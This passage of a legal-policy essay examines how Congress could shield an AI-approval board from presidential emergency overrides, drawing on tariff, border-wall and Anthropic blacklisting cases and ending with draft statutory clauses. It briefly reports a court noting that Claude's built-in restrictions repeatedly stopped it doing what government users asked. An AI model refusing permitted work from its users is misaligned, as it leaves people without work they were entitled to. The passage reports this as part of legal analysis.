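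Even placing an office in the legislative branch might not stop a president from trying to dismiss its head. President Trump tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay while her lawsuit continued but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not rule on whether the dismissal was lawful.

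### Control of the money

Congress could also forbid the government to spend money on AI systems the board has not approved: "No funds made available by any Act may be used to train, acquire or operate an AI system for which this Act requires approval that the Board has not given." This would matter most if the government ran the AI project or the Pentagon were the main customer. Dismissing the board wouldn't release the money, though newly appointed members could release it by granting approval.

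The Constitution gives Congress strong authority over spending, including, as Justice Jackson stressed, military spending. But Congress can't use that authority to control a power that belongs to the president alone. A condition on buying AI systems should survive. If Congress cut off funds for using an already approved model to repel an attack, the president would have a better argument that it was interfering with military command. A condition that denied salaries to named officials would fail because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) that such a measure punished them without trial.

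Presidents have occasionally spent money despite such conditions. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five prisoners held at Guantánamo Bay for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors found the Pentagon had broken the spending law, but the exchange had already happened. Some unlawful spending is a federal crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president controls the department. A spending condition also doesn't restrict a company that pays for the run with its own money.

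### Enforcement by people the president cannot dismiss

The president's instruction was so effective because only the attorney general could sue companies for the penalties in the TikTok act. An AI statute could avoid this dependence on one official by letting people outside the executive branch enforce the ban.

The developer could resist an order to start an unapproved run. In *Cook*, the Court confirmed that people can often ask a judge to stop an official's unlawful act even if Congress has not expressly given them a right to sue. But the company may want the run to go ahead, so the statute should also let others sue the company. A competitor that obeyed the board would be a good plaintiff because it could show that the unlawful run cost it business.

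A member of the public who feared a catastrophe would find it harder to sue. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and a risk shared by the whole population may not count. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't waive the injury requirement. It could try to avoid the problem by letting private people sue on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty, as it already does for fraud against the government. Several judges have questioned whether those suits are constitutional, and *Slaughter* will encourage those judges because it treats suing for the United States as a core executive power.

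State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and Congress already lets them enforce some federal consumer laws. Their constitutional position is better than that of private people who sue for the government, though the Supreme Court suggested in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could weaken the presidency by handing federal enforcement to the states. It would be safer for Congress to say that its AI statute does not displace state law. States could then pass their own bans on unapproved training runs and enforce them against companies within their borders. The president could not pardon violations of those bans. The federal government could still argue that a state had interfered with a military contract, so the statute should expressly allow states to apply their bans to federal contractors.

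## Whether courts enforce limits on emergency powers in time

Supporters of exclusion and supremacy clauses expect judges to enforce them, while skeptics expect judges to defer to the president or rule too late to matter. Recent cases give each side some support, partly because a judge hearing a challenge to an emergency order may have to decide separately whether there is an emergency, whether the statute allows the measure the president chose, and whether the plaintiffs are entitled to a ruling.

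Judges almost never reject a president's claim that there is an emergency. They are much more willing to rule that a statute does not allow what he did. Even then, challengers can lose because the law gave them no right to sue, or win only after the order has had its effect.

### Judging whether there is an emergency

The NEA does not define an emergency, which leaves judges with no standard for rejecting a president's declaration. No court appears to have ever struck down a declaration on the ground that the emergency did not exist. When importers challenged President Trump's tariffs under IEEPA, the government argued that courts could not review his declarations at all, and the Supreme Court decided the case without resolving that question.

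A judge can do more if Congress has defined the conditions for using an emergency power. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. On May 7, 2026, the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, ruled 2–1 that President Trump's 10% surcharge was unlawful. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*, the majority accepted the facts in his proclamation as true but found that the trade deficit and several other shortfalls described there were not balance-of-payments deficits as Congress understood the term in 1974.

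The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) points out that the government itself had made much the same distinction in an earlier tariff case. But the ruling may not last. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, suspended it on June 11 in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2026). The law firm's later note, *Section 122 Tariff Remains in Place Following Appeals Court Ruling* (2026), took that order to mean that the government would probably win.

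A statute that lets anyone override the board in an emergency should therefore define the emergency by facts a judge can check, such as a stated number of likely deaths. A judge may still defer to the president's evidence, but the government will have to produce some.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The tariff case reached the Supreme Court as a dispute about the measure the president had used. In early 2025 President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and another over trade deficits. Under the first, he put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. Under the second, he put duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

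On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the statute lists nine things the president may do, without mentioning tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

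Roberts gave a further reason that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court is especially wary when an official claims to find such a power in an old law that nobody has used that way. The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected a nearly identical argument in 2023, in the case on President Biden's student debt cancellation. He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

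Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case and declined to rely on the doctrine.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed them in 1971 under a law with the same wording, and a court had upheld them. Kavanaugh found it odd that a president could block every import from China but couldn't impose even a one-dollar tariff on one. He would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. Thomas added in a separate dissent that the constitutional limits on delegating Congress's powers did not bar the tariffs, because those limits protect core private rights and importing goods is only a privilege.

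The decision is good evidence that a majority will hold a president to the text of an emergency law, even when he says that the country's prosperity depends on the measure. It is weaker evidence of how the justices would treat an order to train a powerful AI model. Everyone in the case, including the government, agreed that the president has no peacetime power of his own over tariffs, whereas a president who overrode the board would probably claim military powers of his own. Roberts also limited his answer on foreign affairs to tariffs. The doctrine might still help the board, since using a 1950 law on industrial production to order an AGI training run looks like the kind of new power found in an old law that the doctrine was meant to prevent. But with a plain exclusion clause, the board would not need to win over justices who disagree about the doctrine.

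Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might change little, because the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". President Trump announced the Section 122 surcharge the same day, and it took effect four days later, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court keeps Trump's 10 percent global tariff in place*. By October, challengers were in court over tariffs on Canadian goods under a third law. Each change of statute meant a new lawsuit, which supports forbidding a second override of the same board decision, even if the president cites a different power.

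### Two rulings on one blacklisting

Judges defer most to findings about national security, but two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In two letters dated March 3, 2026, the Pentagon told the company that it was a supply chain risk. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that each letter relied on a different statute and that Anthropic had to challenge them separately.

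One statute defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled on August 27, 2026 that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. She accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but found no articulable reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing official policy.

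The other statute covers manipulation by "any person" that would disrupt or deny the use of a product. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under that law on September 25, over one dissent, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

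The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains a good part of this, which supports the view that wording matters. It probably doesn't explain everything, because Lin and Katsas also interpreted the refusals differently. Lin described one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with a commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. Katsas treated the refusals as support for the Pentagon's fears.

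The D.C. Circuit had earlier declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A board defending a refusal would have more than lost revenue to cite, if the judges believed its account of the danger.

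### The border wall and the right to sue

In February 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. He signed the spending law and declared an emergency on the same day. The declaration let him use the military construction power, 10 U.S.C. § 2808, to which he planned to turn for $3.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays Injunction*. He also took $2.5 billion through section 8005 of a defense spending law, which allows transfers without an emergency.

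Section 8005 allows transfers for unforeseen military needs, but not for anything Congress has refused to fund. The environmental group Sierra Club and a coalition of border communities sued. On May 24 a federal judge in California ruled that section 8005 did not cover the wall, and in June he permanently blocked the use of the money.

On July 26, 2019, the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed. The majority in *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019) explained its decision in one sentence, saying the government had made a sufficient showing that the challengers had "no cause of action", meaning no legal right to bring that particular claim. A person can suffer a real injury and still lack a cause of action. The government argued that Congress wrote section 8005 to govern its own dealings with the Pentagon, not to protect people who hike near the border.

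Justice Stephen Breyer proposed a compromise that would have let the government sign the contracts but not spend the money or start building. The government had told the Court that it would lose the money if it didn't sign by September 30, while the challengers feared the damage from construction. No other justice joined Breyer's opinion.

In December 2019 the California judge also ruled against the use of section 2808, but suspended his order. An appeals court agreed with him about both powers in 2020. The challengers warned that the government would finish the wall before the courts decided the case, and on July 31, 2020 the Supreme Court again refused to stop the work, as Law360's *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019) records. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office. In July 2021 the Court set aside the lower rulings on the transfers because circumstances had changed, and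 it never decided whether either power covered the wall.

The transfer ruling is the more worrying part of this history for an AI board. Congress had already written the kind of spending limit that could back up a board's refusals, and a trial judge and an appeals court found that the government had broken it. Construction continued because Congress had not stated in the limit who could enforce it.

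### How long the rulings took

The table shows the number of days from each order, including the June 2026 export order to Anthropic. It also includes the steel seizure as an example of how fast the courts have moved.

| Order | First ruling | Final or latest ruling | While the case went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, April 8, 1952 | 21 days | 55 days | The government kept the mills |
| Border-wall emergency, February 15, 2019 | 98 days | None on the merits from the Supreme Court; emergency ended after 705 days | The blocked transfers resumed from day 161 |
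| TikTok order, August 6, 2020 | 51 days (refused a block); 52 days (blocked the app-store ban) | No final ruling; latest block after 123 days | The app stayed available |
| Drug tariffs, February 1, 2025 | 116 days | 384 days | Importers kept paying |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | 56 days | 324 days | Importers kept paying |
| Section 122 surcharge, February 20, 2026 | 76 days | Suspension of the ruling after 111 days | Nearly all importers kept paying |
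| Ban on Anthropic's products, February 27, 2026 | 27 days | 181 days, in the trial court | The first ruling blocked the ban |
| Anthropic's exclusion under the second statute, March 3, 2026 | Under 77 days (refused to suspend it) | 206 days | The exclusion stayed in force |
| Export order on Anthropic's models, June 12, 2026 | None before it ended | None before it ended | It lasted 18 days |

The fastest first ruling took three days longer than the export order lasted. The Commerce Department ended that order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). DW reported that it did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security risks. Companies have a strong reason to settle within weeks if they expect a ruling to take months.

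Counting from the date of the order makes judges look slower than they are, because the count includes the time challengers take to sue. Anthropic sued over the February ban on March 9 and won a preliminary ruling 17 days later. If it had sued on the day of the export letter and a judge had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before the order ended. Judges can also act faster when an order has a fixed start date, as the TikTok ban did.

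Whether an emergency measure stays in force during litigation matters at least as much as when the final ruling comes. The government lost the tariff case in every court that decided it, yet it kept collecting the duties for about nine months after its first defeat because the lower courts suspended their own rulings. Importers can at least seek refunds, though Justice Kavanaugh expected the process to be a "mess". No equivalent remedy exists for a training run completed while a case is pending.

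### A right to sue

The border-wall case is the best argument for stating in the statute who may sue. The clause could read: "Any person injured by an override may sue the officials who carry it out, and the court may set the override aside." Government lawyers would then be unable to argue that Congress meant the limit to be a matter only between itself and the executive.

The clause should name the officials because a suit against a president's own order is harder to win. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and directed relief at the agencies, but she rejected the argument that President Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering them to stop using the company's products. She relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

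Without the power to "set the override aside," a judge may protect only the people who sued. *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (Allen, Dvoretzky and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trade court blocked the Section 122 surcharge for three plaintiffs, while every other importer still owed it. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that trial judges generally may not issue orders that protect everyone. An AI override needs a different remedy. If a competitor wins a case over an unlawful training run, an order that protects only the competitor makes little sense, because the run either goes ahead or stops.

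### The plaintiffs to name

Since Congress can't waive the requirement of a concrete injury, the list of plaintiffs should begin with people who can show a loss. If the government takes an approved model offline, these include the model's developer and customers. If it orders a run to start after the board refused it, the best plaintiffs are a competitor that obeyed the board or a state whose own property is at risk.

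The board knows the most about its own decision, but it may not be able to sue. The Justice Department could object that two parts of the executive branch can't sue each other, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the members who had voted to sue. The statute could still give the board its own lawyers and the right to submit evidence in lawsuits brought by others.

Members of Congress are an even weaker choice of plaintiff. The Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which let the president cancel individual spending items, allowed any member to challenge it in court. Six members did, but in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court dismissed their case because the power they said was lost belonged to Congress as a whole and no one had singled them out. The Court struck the act down the next year, after the president had used it and the people who lost money had sued.

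The Court left open a narrow exception for legislators whose votes were enough to defeat a measure that officials then treated as passed. If the board's statute required Congress to approve an override, the Senate voted no, and the president went ahead anyway, the senators who voted no might qualify. A whole chamber may also have a stronger claim to standing than its individual members. The House sued over the border-wall money, and a trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing. An appeals court partly disagreed in September 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the change of president. The statute can authorize either house to sue, but it should not depend on such a suit.

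### One court and a deadline

A statute that names the court for challenges avoids time-consuming arguments over where to sue. The two small businesses that brought *Learning Resources* won in the federal trial court in Washington, but the Supreme Court held that only the trade court could hear such cases and ordered the dismissal of their suit. The Court could still strike down the tariffs because five other businesses and 12 states had sued in the trade court.

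The clause has to cover every power that someone might use against the board, or a company could end up in two courts, as Anthropic did. The choice of court also matters because an appeals court normally works from the government's written record, while a trial judge can hear witnesses. Lin used a declaration from an Anthropic executive, who explained that the company could not access its models once the Pentagon had installed them. Sending every case to one court also means that a single unfavorable panel can decide the matter for everyone, unless the Supreme Court steps in.

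The statute behind the D.C. Circuit case gives a company 60 days to file but sets no deadline for the judges to decide. Congress has set such deadlines elsewhere. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a company can challenge an order to hand over communications, and the judge normally has 30 days to decide but can extend that deadline.

A deadline for the court to rule does little on its own, because nobody can penalize a judge for missing it. The statute should instead make the override expire unless the court upholds it in time: "An order to begin a run that the Board has refused lapses if the court has not upheld it within 14 days." A short deadline may still help the government in some cases, because judges who have to rule in days see mainly the evidence that officials choose to show them, and many will hesitate to reject a national security warning with so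 little evidence.

### An automatic stay

A stay suspends an order while a court considers it. Challengers normally have to persuade a judge that they are likely to win and will suffer serious harm in the meantime. An automatic stay removes that step: "The filing of a suit under this section suspends any order to begin or continue a training run that the Board has refused."

This remedy would address the timing problem better than any other, because delay would work against the government. Congress seems to have the power to enact it. A 1996 law on prison conditions automatically suspends certain court orders against prisons if a judge does not rule in time on a request to end them. The Supreme Court upheld that provision in *Miller v. French* (2000), though it left open whether the time allowed might be too short to be fair. But that law suspends court orders, and a president would argue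 that suspending a presidential order about national defense interferes with the president's constitutional powers.

People can also sue just to gain time. Immigration law once suspended most deportations automatically when the person appealed, and Congress repealed that rule in 1996 as part of an effort to speed up removals. An automatic stay carries less risk when it delays a run that the board has refused, since the run was not supposed to happen anyway. It carries much more risk when it suspends an order to take a dangerous model offline, because the developer could put the model back in service by filing a complaint. The automatic stay should therefore apply only to orders to start a run.

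A stay modeled on Breyer's compromise could let the company reserve chips and prepare data but not begin training, so that the government would lose little time if it won.

Congress should also deal with the opposite kind of stay, in which a higher court suspends a ruling against the government, as the Supreme Court did in 2019. The statute could declare that an unapproved run causes irreparable harm and require appeals courts to keep the run on hold unless they find the override lawful. Lower courts would probably comply, but it is much less certain that the Supreme Court would accept such a limit on its own emergency orders.

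### Written findings

When a statute requires written findings, a judge can test them. The statute that Lin applied requires the defense secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell congressional committees which measures he considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase in his papers without discussing any alternatives, and he sent the committees six identical notices. Lin inferred that he had never made the reasoned determination that Congress required.

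The record hurt the government in other ways. The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In a March 17 declaration, the official responsible warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he cited only the risk of tampering in future updates. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, he had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

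The board's statute could build on this by requiring the official to sign the findings before the override takes effect. It could also limit the government in court to the reasons in those findings, so that an official could not replace a weak reason with a better one after someone sued. The findings should identify the board decision, describe the harm that obeying it would cause, and explain why each less drastic option listed in the statute would not work.

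But the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a statute that also requires a written finding on less intrusive measures. Such a requirement is mostly useful against officials who act first and look for reasons later. It would be much harder to win a case against an official who spent a week writing a careful memorandum and did not vent his anger at the board on social media.

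## Whether Congress acts when it is notified

Telling Congress about an override and letting it vote will protect a board only if members use that vote. Reformers expect them to, at least when the stakes are high, while skeptics such as Posner and Vermeule expect them to complain and then give way. For four decades after the NEA became law in 1976, members hardly reviewed emergencies, though the law required it. Since 2019 majorities have voted against several emergencies, but Congress has ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency.

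### The reviews Congress skipped

Representative Romano Mazzoli, a Kentucky Democrat, told the House in 1975 that the NEA's six-monthly reviews would force members to confront emergencies and accept "the blame as well as the glory".

Congress kept up the reviews for about a year. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee twice considered President Carter's emergency over the hostages in Iran, and both times told him it saw no reason to end the emergency. The committee's chair, Frank Church, had also led the inquiry that produced the act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end another emergency until 2005. Goitein counts more than 90 reviews that Congress should have held by 2024.

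The Iran emergency is now the oldest in force. Of the 52 emergencies The Conference Board counted in June 2025, all but three involved IEEPA. The president has to notify Congress of each renewal, but Congress does not have to respond. When the notice renewing the Burma emergency reached the House in 2026, the presiding officer had it read, referred it to the Foreign Affairs Committee and ordered it printed, according to the Congressional Record.

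Congress sometimes leaves an emergency in place because members agree with it. In July 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five sanctions emergencies, including those on Libya and Syria, and none received more than 30 votes. But if Congress did not respond to an override of an AI board, nobody could tell whether members agreed with the override or had not read the notice.

The first resolution to end an emergency may have worked without a vote. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush used emergency powers to suspend minimum-wage rules for rebuilding work. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency on October 20, and Bush ended it himself on November 3, a day before the committee's deadline for considering the resolution. Bush may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests he wanted to avoid a vote.

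### Majorities that could not end an emergency

The border-wall emergency of February 15, 2019 was the first real test. The House voted to end it four days after a member introduced the resolution, and the Senate agreed on March 14, with 12 Republicans in favor. President Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. Congress passed another in September, and he vetoed that too. Since then the Senate has voted to end emergencies more often than the House.

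| Resolution to end an emergency | Senate | House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, February–March 2019 | 59–41 | 245–182 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Border wall, September 2019 | 54–41 | 236–174 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| COVID-19, March 2022 | 48–47 | No vote | Died in the House |
| COVID-19, November 2022 | 62–36 | No vote | Died in the House |
| COVID-19, February–March 2023 | 68–23 | 229–197 | Signed |
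| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | 51–48 | No vote | Stalled in the House |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | 52–48 | No vote | Stalled in the House |
| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | 50–46 | No vote | Stalled in the House |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | 51–47 | No vote | Stalled in the House |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | No vote | 219–211 | Stalled in the Senate |

The first override attempt in 2019 fell 38 votes short in the House, and the second fell seven short in the Senate. The news site Legis1 points out that neither chamber came close to two thirds on the Canada tariffs. The Senate rejected an earlier resolution on the worldwide tariffs in April 2025. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the tariffs, thinks it would have passed if two senators had not missed the vote.

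Members have also forced votes during a war. In July 2026, the House voted 214–208 to require congressional approval for military action in Iran, its second such vote (Jalonick, 2026, *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*). In September, the Senate rejected a House resolution on the war 49–50 (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*).

Congress does sometimes act. Members of the president's own party have repeatedly voted against him, even though in February 2026 he threatened Republicans who opposed his tariffs with defeat in their primaries (Fortune, 2026). But if a statute lets an override continue until Congress votes to end it, ending it would require far more of those members to vote against him than ever have.

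### How the House stopped counting days

Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the NEA gives the committee 15 calendar days to report it and the full chamber three more to vote. If the House committee misses its deadline, any member can move to take the resolution away from it. Opponents of the tariffs planned to use this procedure, and Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, introduced a resolution to end the Canada emergency on March 6, 2025.

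That month House Republicans adopted a rule under which each remaining day of the 2025 session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions on the emergencies of February 1, which covered Canada, Mexico and China (wording reprinted by the National Taxpayers Union). The 15 days therefore could not run out that session. Roll Call (2025) explained that committees could now block such resolutions by not acting on them, unless House leaders brought them up or a majority of members signed a petition to force a vote.

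In April the House extended the ban to the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs. In September Republican leaders put a further extension into a procedural measure for unrelated bills. At first six Republicans joined the Democrats against it, enough to defeat it. The leaders held the five-minute vote open for 46 minutes while they persuaded three of the six to switch, according to Deseret News (2025). The ban also made Senate votes look pointless, since the House would not take up anything the Senate passed.

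The ban expired at the end of January 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson tried to renew it through July 31, arguing that the president's trade policies had been "a great benefit to the country", as The Washington Times (2026) reported. On February 10 the House defeated the renewal 217 to 214, with three Republicans joining every Democrat. The House passed Meeks's resolution the next day, 342 days after he introduced it, whereas the NEA's deadlines would have allowed 18 days.

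The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee on February 12, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*. It could not be filibustered, so a simple majority could have passed it. Eight days later, before Congress had sent the president any resolution, the Supreme Court gave importers relief by ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. House Democrats had planned to force a vote on the Brazil emergency the following week, but the ruling made that resolution nearly useless, according to Weiss (2026).

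The House does not appear to have revived the ban since, so it is no longer in force. A majority could adopt another at any time, and the new House will write its own rules in January 2027.

The February debate also revealed a problem with the question members vote on under the NEA. President Trump had declared the Canada emergency over fentanyl, and the resolution would have ended the whole emergency. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, therefore accused the resolution's supporters of ignoring thousands of overdose deaths, while Meeks mostly wanted to talk about prices. A separate vote on the override of an AI board would avoid this confusion.

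### Why one chamber can switch off a fast track

The Constitution lets each house of Congress make its own rules. Congress therefore enacts statutory fast-track procedures as rules of the two houses, and either house can waive, suspend or change them for itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expedited Procedures in the House* (2015) explains. It does not need agreement from the other house or the president. The NEA has a clause acknowledging this.

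Both parties have taken advantage of it. In 2019 the Democratic House wanted to end the border-wall emergency, but it still suspended the NEA's procedure for any later resolution so that its leaders could control the timing. In June 2021 the Democrats suspended the procedure for a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona, the sponsor, introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House extended the suspension to every resolution on that emergency. The suspension was still in force when the Senate passed its two resolutions in 2022.

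Prohibiting either house from waiving the procedure wouldn't solve this, because either house could change that rule too. But a chamber's rules govern only its own proceedings, so they can't change how long a president's order has legal force. If the board's statute ends an override after ten days without approval, House leaders who suspend the deadline for a vote can't extend the override, and the delay would make it more likely to lapse.

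The statute should set the fast-track timetable and the override's expiry in separate sections. The expiry section would read: "An override ends 240 hours after the official signs it, unless a joint resolution approving it has become law. No rule of either House affects this period." Counting in hours also avoids disputes over what counts as a day.

This arrangement gives congressional leaders a new power to defeat a justified override by refusing to schedule a vote, even if most members support it. That risk is acceptable when the board has refused a training run, since the president can still ask the board to reconsider. It is more serious when an official has taken a dangerous model offline, which is one reason to let the board confirm that kind of order.

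### The inspectors general

The tariff fights began with a public declaration, but on the night of January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the notice that the law required. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one and, since 2022, must include detailed reasons specific to each case.

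Charles Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the president asking for the notice and the reasons. Congress did nothing to restore the officials. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that the president had broken the law. But she refused to order their reinstatement, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

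Her reasoning seriously threatens any notification duty. The government could argue that the president would have overridden the board anyway, so the missing notice made no difference. The statute should therefore provide: "The court shall set aside an override made without the required notice, whether or not the President could have made the same override with notice."

Notice would be worth having even if Congress did nothing with it, because others could act during the notice period. An inspector general with 30 days left could have finished a report or briefed a committee. A board with 72 hours' notice of a training run could publish its safety findings, and a competitor could ask a court to stop the run.

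### Pennsylvania's 21-day limit

Pennsylvania has tried the automatic expiry that reformers want for the NEA. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, declared an emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. State law limited it to 90 days but allowed him to renew it. Both houses of the Republican-controlled legislature voted to end it in June 2020, but the state's supreme court ruled that their resolution had to go to Wolf, who could veto it. *Chadha* had created much the same obstacle for Congress.

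Pennsylvania's legislators responded by amending the state constitution, which took votes in two successive legislatures and a referendum. In May 2021 voters narrowly approved two changes. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's signature. In June the legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency but left many regulations suspended until the autumn.

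That vote is fairly weak evidence that legislators will show courage in a crisis, because by then vaccines were widely available and the emergency was 15 months old. Wolf's emergency declaration over opioid deaths better shows what the time limit did. He had renewed it repeatedly since January 2018. When he needed the legislature's consent in August 2021, its leaders declined to extend it, and it lapsed without any legislator having to cast a recorded vote against fighting addiction.

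The limit has not stopped a governor from acting quickly. When a fire destroyed part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in June 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro declared an emergency the next day, and temporary lanes opened 11 days later. This kind of road work can be done within three weeks, and ending the emergency once the lanes are open harms no one.

Congress could copy the 21-day limit into an ordinary statute, but a later Congress could repeal it just as easily. Pennsylvania's legislators would need another referendum to remove theirs. Three weeks would also be far too long for many decisions about AI.

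### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea is the best recent example of a legislature acting quickly. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The constitution requires a president to notify the National Assembly without delay and to lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. Yoon never sent the notice. Legislators learned of the declaration from the news, and some, including the speaker, climbed a fence to get past the police.

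Soldiers had entered the building when the assembly voted at about 1 a.m. All 190 members present, out of 300, demanded an end to martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it. The assembly impeached him later that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

This is strong evidence that a legislature can act within hours, but the conditions were unusually good. Most members were in or near the capital, everyone could see what was happening, and the constitution gave them a vote that the president could not veto. Soldiers also held back from using lethal force. An American override might come in an unpublished letter during the August recess, and the president could veto a resolution to end it.

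Even that response was too late to keep troops out of the National Election Commission. Soldiers entered its offices within minutes of the declaration, took the night staff's phones and photographed computer servers. They stayed for about three hours and left because of the vote, which could not undo what they had already seen or copied. Someone with access to an AI company's servers could copy a model's weights in a similar time, and lifting the order afterwards would not retrieve the copy.

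### Limits of hours, days and weeks

A short time limit on an emergency override can't protect a decision that the government can undo within hours. If the president orders a company to publish a model's weights or give the Pentagon a copy, the order will have been carried out before even a legislature as fast as South Korea's could vote. Such orders therefore need approval in advance, and a lack of response should count as refusal. If an order could instead take effect after 72 hours by default, the protection would depend on Congress stopping the president within three days.

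Limits measured in days make more sense for an order to start a large training run, which usually takes weeks or months. The fastest passage of a resolution to end an emergency by both houses, in September 2019, took 17 days from introduction. Unless members moved much faster than they have under the NEA, a ten-day limit would therefore end most overrides before Congress approved them, as it should when the board has refused the run.

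Congress moves faster after an attack, as it did in September 2001. A ten-day limit would probably stop an override that divided Congress, but a frightened majority could approve one in time. A drafter could guard against this by requiring a second vote to continue the run after 30 days, when members would know more about the attack and the model.

Limits measured in weeks are suitable only for orders that officials can reverse, such as one to take a model offline, and they can be too long even for those. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so Pennsylvania's limit would not have shortened it.

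## A model set of clauses tested against four emergencies

The text below is illustrative and has not been introduced as a bill. It assumes that other sections create a five-member board, limit the dismissal of its members, and define "covered training run" and "covered system". The section creating the board also needs careful drafting. *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the FRONTIER Act relies on a new under secretary of commerce to carry out much of the law, but creates the post in a single line of its definitions.

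### The clauses

> **Section 1. Approval.** (a) A person may not begin, continue or resume a covered training run, or use or release a covered system, unless at least four members of the Board have approved it in a recorded vote and the Board has not withdrawn the approval.
> (b) A vacancy, the lack of a quorum or the passage of time is not approval. No person has a right to approval before the Board grants it.
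> (c) "Person" includes a federal agency. A company that violates this section owes up to $20,000,000 for each day of the violation.

Because the text fixes the number of votes required, a president can't lower it by dismissing members. Courts usually read "person" to exclude the government, so without subsection (c) the Pentagon could train the model itself. The sentence about rights follows *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, in case the developer claims the government denied it due process.

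> **Section 2. Powers that officials may not use.** (a) An official, including the President, may not override a decision of the Board by using any authority to act in an emergency or for national defense, national security or foreign policy.
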